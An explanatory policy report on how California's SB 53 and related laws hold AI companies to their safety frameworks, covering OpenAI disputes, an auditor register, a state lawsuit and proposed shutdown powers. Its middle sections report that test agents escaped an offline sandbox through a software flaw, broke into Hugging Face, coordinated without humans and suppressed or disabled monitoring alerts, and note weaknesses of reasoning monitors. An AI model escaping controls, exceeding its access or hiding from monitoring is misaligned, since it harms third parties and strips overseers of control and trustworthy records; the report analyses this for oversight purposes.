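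Redactions make breaches harder to find. A company may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must keep the full version. The Attorney General could demand that version in an investigation, but the act gives no official the job of routinely comparing it with the public one.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company makes 20 firm promises and another makes two, filling the rest of its framework with phrases such as "may consider". In any year, each company has a 10% chance of breaking any given promise, and the state proves a fifth of the breaches and obtains the maximum fine. The expected yearly penalties are:

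20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $400,000

2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $40,000

Neither sum matters much to a company with revenue above $500 million. But the more careful company also faces more bad publicity and legal work, and its lawyers may well advise it to write like the other company. There are also reasons to make firm promises, which can reassure customers and recruits, and the EU Code requires measurable risk tiers.

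### Who would notice a broken promise

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases as a result. It also points out that the law sets no minimum standard, that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, and that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk has no statutory duty to reduce it.

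The group was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, so it had reason to emphasize the act's gaps. Its last point needs qualifying, because a company's own framework may oblige it to reduce a risk it finds. But its account of verification matches the text of the act, which requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't require any agency to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

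California's legislature responded with two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The sponsor of AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws regulate who may carry out an audit and how, as Mondaq explains, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

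AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law must be registered. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject being audited. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what the audit could not establish, and how to fix any deficiencies.

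SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This might persuade companies to pay for audits, but it also gives them a reason to prefer auditors whose reports will look good in court.

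California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the laws, gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the credential. Mondaq lists 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register.

Rules about past jobs don't remove the pressure of being paid by the company under review. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict herself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported.

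Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Because the same few companies are covered by both the Illinois and California laws, the first compulsory audit of a Californian company's safety framework will probably happen under Illinois law.

Europe has given its regulator the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Office has used these powers, because it can request documents from a company without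 announcing it.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

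The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the High rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which this model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

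Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The facts were also uncertain, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

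OpenAI therefore handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It treated the model as highly capable at hacking because it could not rule that capability out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated that capability. The framework may have allowed both decisions, but someone reading it could not have predicted them.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public. So it is still unclear whether a company can resolve an ambiguity in its framework by explaining it in the system card released with a model. The Attorney General could treat such an explanation as a modification of the framework, and the company would have to publish a justification if the modification were material. A company that adopted a new architecture would probably find many more ambiguous sentences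 in a framework it had written for language models.

In September, the Midas Project made a further allegation, which is easier to check, about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI adopted in May to meet its legal obligations. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, describes the complaint. Under the framework, OpenAI is to assess every new model for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three in each category. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

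OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's answer works better for some risk categories than for others. The two documents describe the highest level of cyber risk in nearly the same words, so readers can roughly infer the rating under one from the rating under the other. If the Midas Project is right, the documents have no such match for loss of control. SB 53 also requires a transparency report to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework, and a tier looks very much like a result, though OpenAI might reply that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them.

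### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

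The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI employees said at a security conference in August that the agents had used message boards to work together without human involvement (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had published much about how it would handle models like these. At the High level, its Preparedness Framework called for tighter security and safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company used a model heavily for its own research. At the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, less than two months old at the time of the attack, had a section on how OpenAI would detect, investigate and report critical safety incidents.

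Several safety experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack on Hugging Face may not have used the most severe ones. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. The agents had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to repeat its February argument about long-range autonomy.

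Outsiders supplied much of what the public later learned. OpenAI has said it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Independent researchers then found more incidents, and OpenAI began to disclose others voluntarily. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

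Answering questions from the Attorney General, OpenAI said it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

### What SB 53 required before release

Most of SB 53's duties do not wait for a release, but few of them would have told the public about these tests.

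| Duty under SB 53 | Did it apply to an unreleased frontier model under test? | What the public could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published framework | Yes | The promises, but not whether the company was keeping them |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Nothing, unless somebody showed that a statement was false |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, for assessments of internal use that the company had made | Nothing, because the summaries are confidential |
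| Publish a transparency report | No | Nothing until release |
| Report critical safety incidents | Only if the event met the definition | An anonymous, combined summary once a year, starting in January 2027 |

Because outside testing doesn't count as deployment, OpenAI could have invited a dozen teams to test its unreleased model without having to publish anything about it.

It is less clear whether the company had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from this attack. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the act limits the term "catastrophic risk" to risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

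The remaining definition comes closest. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, and that the agents were in a test that encouraged hacking. The Attorney General could reply that the agents were encouraged to attack a practice target, not to escape OpenAI's controls.

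Newsom's executive order asked officials to consider widening the definition to include a range of recently reported losses of control. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition would cover, which suggests that the governor's office doubted whether the current one does. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders have no direct way to find out.

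None of these gaps came from a change in architecture. The agents ran on language models, and the definition did not clearly fit because legislators had expected either physical harm or a model that deceived its developer. A new kind of system could cause harm that fits the definition even less well. For example, if a hospital's assistant learned a dangerous habit from its users, it might harm patients for months while staying fully under control and hiding nothing.

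### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the opening summary mentions SB 53. In the summary, Bonta bases his argument on what OpenAI told the public and what it then did.

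Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He says the company failed to follow its own internal policies, removed safeguards from experimental models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges similar attacks, which came to light later, on government databases and on OpenAI's own systems, where agents obtained administrator access.

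The nuisance claim relies less on OpenAI's statements and could succeed even if the company had published nothing about safety. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and according to IBTimes UK, the state considers the potential harm from unsafe testing greater than its social value.

SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and so lets the state use a breach of another statute as evidence of unfair competition. But Bonta is asking for the older law's penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, not SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 customers and treated each as a separate violation, the penalty would be $25 million per defendant.

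The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53, the state can collect a penalty for a broken promise. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Under the older laws, he also doesn't have to prove that a model exceeded 10^26 operations or that the danger met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 allows this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws.

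OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to test agents in more isolated environments.

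Pusateri's point has some support, since KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But other companies' failures don't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses it of withholding details about the full range of incidents. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will continue to. If Bonta is right, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to compare the company's statements with its conduct, and a member of the public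 with only a transparency report would have far less chance of doing so.

### Which checks depend on the architecture

The disputes of 2026 required different amounts of technical knowledge to resolve.

| Check | Example from 2026 | Knowledge of the model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published what it had to publish? | The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra | Almost none |
| Do its statements match its records? | Whether OpenAI supervised its tests as closely as it claimed | Some, mainly to read the logs |
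| Did the condition attached to a promise apply? | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy | A great deal |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | Whether the agents' hacking ability was Critical | The most |

The first two checks would need little change for a new architecture. Suppose the company with the hospital assistant promises to test each of its 1,000 copies every month. After six months, an auditor should find 6,000 test records. If there are only 5,100, the auditor can report the 900 missing records without knowing how the copies learn. But the auditor would have to understand the system to judge whether the 5,100 recorded tests would have caught a dangerous copy.

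Conditions can make a safety promise harder to check, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI had promised the safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating, an auditor could have settled the dispute by checking the rating and looking for the safeguards. Because the promise also had a condition about autonomy, the auditor would have needed a reliable test of autonomy, which OpenAI said it did not have. There would be fewer reliable tests after an architecture change, so promises with few technical conditions would be easier to enforce.

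Comparing statements with records also depends on the records being trustworthy. In his complaint, Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who relied only on alerts would have concluded that nothing had gone wrong. Under any architecture, companies could reduce this problem by storing logs where the agents cannot reach them.

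According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written prompts to restrain them. An auditor can confirm that a company turned its monitor on, but a monitor that searches written reasoning would find little in a model that reasons in numbers. Written prompts would have no effect on a plant controller that reads only sensor data.

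Bonta's legal approach would still work in some cases that SB 53 doesn't cover. SB 53 wouldn't require a framework from a company whose model could attack a power grid but was trained with only 10^24 operations. If the company falsely told customers that it had tested the model in a sealed environment, the Unfair Competition Law could still apply, because that law's terms don't depend on compute, generality or language. But if a company made no safety claims, the state would have nothing to compare with its conduct, which is the problem that SB 53's duty to publish a framework was meant to solve.

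A company can also keep every promise and still release a dangerous system, if it promised too little or didn't know what to look for. Checking whether the company did what it said won't reveal that danger, so somebody has to test the model.

### Standards written by the state

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state stop relying on standards that companies write for themselves. The agency prepared its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

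Licensed independent verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would have enough access to assess models continuously and would send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or expertise. Officials could also consider choosing each company's auditor. This would address the soft pressure Saurous described, because a critical auditor would no longer risk losing a client.

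The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's Cuéllar said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. The Carnegie guide by Ziosi and colleagues, published a few days earlier, also concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

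State standards would remove much of the incentive to promise little, because a company could no longer lower its obligations by rewriting its framework. The main worry is that the standards would go out of date sooner than the companies' own rules, because companies know about a new architecture first and can change their frameworks in a day. After reasoning models and agents arrived, however, companies took between 82 and 530 days to make the relevant revisions.

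How quickly the state's standards went out of date would depend on how detailed they were and who could change them. A standard might require a company to show that it can stop every running copy of its model within an hour. To test a chatbot, the verification organisation could send a stop command to the company's data centres and check that the chatbot stops answering. For the hospital assistant, it would need a different test that included computers in 1,000 hospitals, but the standard could stay the same. Under this division of work, testers control the parts that go out of date fastest and can revise them without waiting for legislators.

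Somebody must also be able to revise the standards. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General write rules, but the legislature removed that power and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes. If the new standards were also written into a statute that no agency could change, a poorly fitting standard could stay in force for a year or more after officials noticed the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models the law covers and what frameworks must contain. California could give a state agency the same power, but companies would then be less certain of their future duties.

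An architecture change could also leave auditors without suitable tests. An organisation licensed for testing language models could approve a plant controller because tests designed for language models found nothing wrong. The state could limit each licence to the kinds of system that the organisation has shown it can test. The first company with a new architecture might then have no qualified auditor, and officials would have to choose between delaying the release and accepting a weaker check.

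Some of the recommendations would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would be useful for any architecture that runs on chips that can be counted. Officials might also use it to anticipate a change of architecture, since automated research could produce new designs faster than human researchers do.

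The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once, that the developer could challenge it in court, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

Even this power rests on an assumption drawn from chatbots, that switching a system off is safe. Customers can usually manage without a chatbot for a day, but if an agent running a chemical plant stopped mid-reaction, the pressure could rise until something burst. The developer would have to show that the agent could first hand control to human operators or bring the plant to a safe state, and inspectors would need to know about chemistry as well as AI to judge whether the plan would work.
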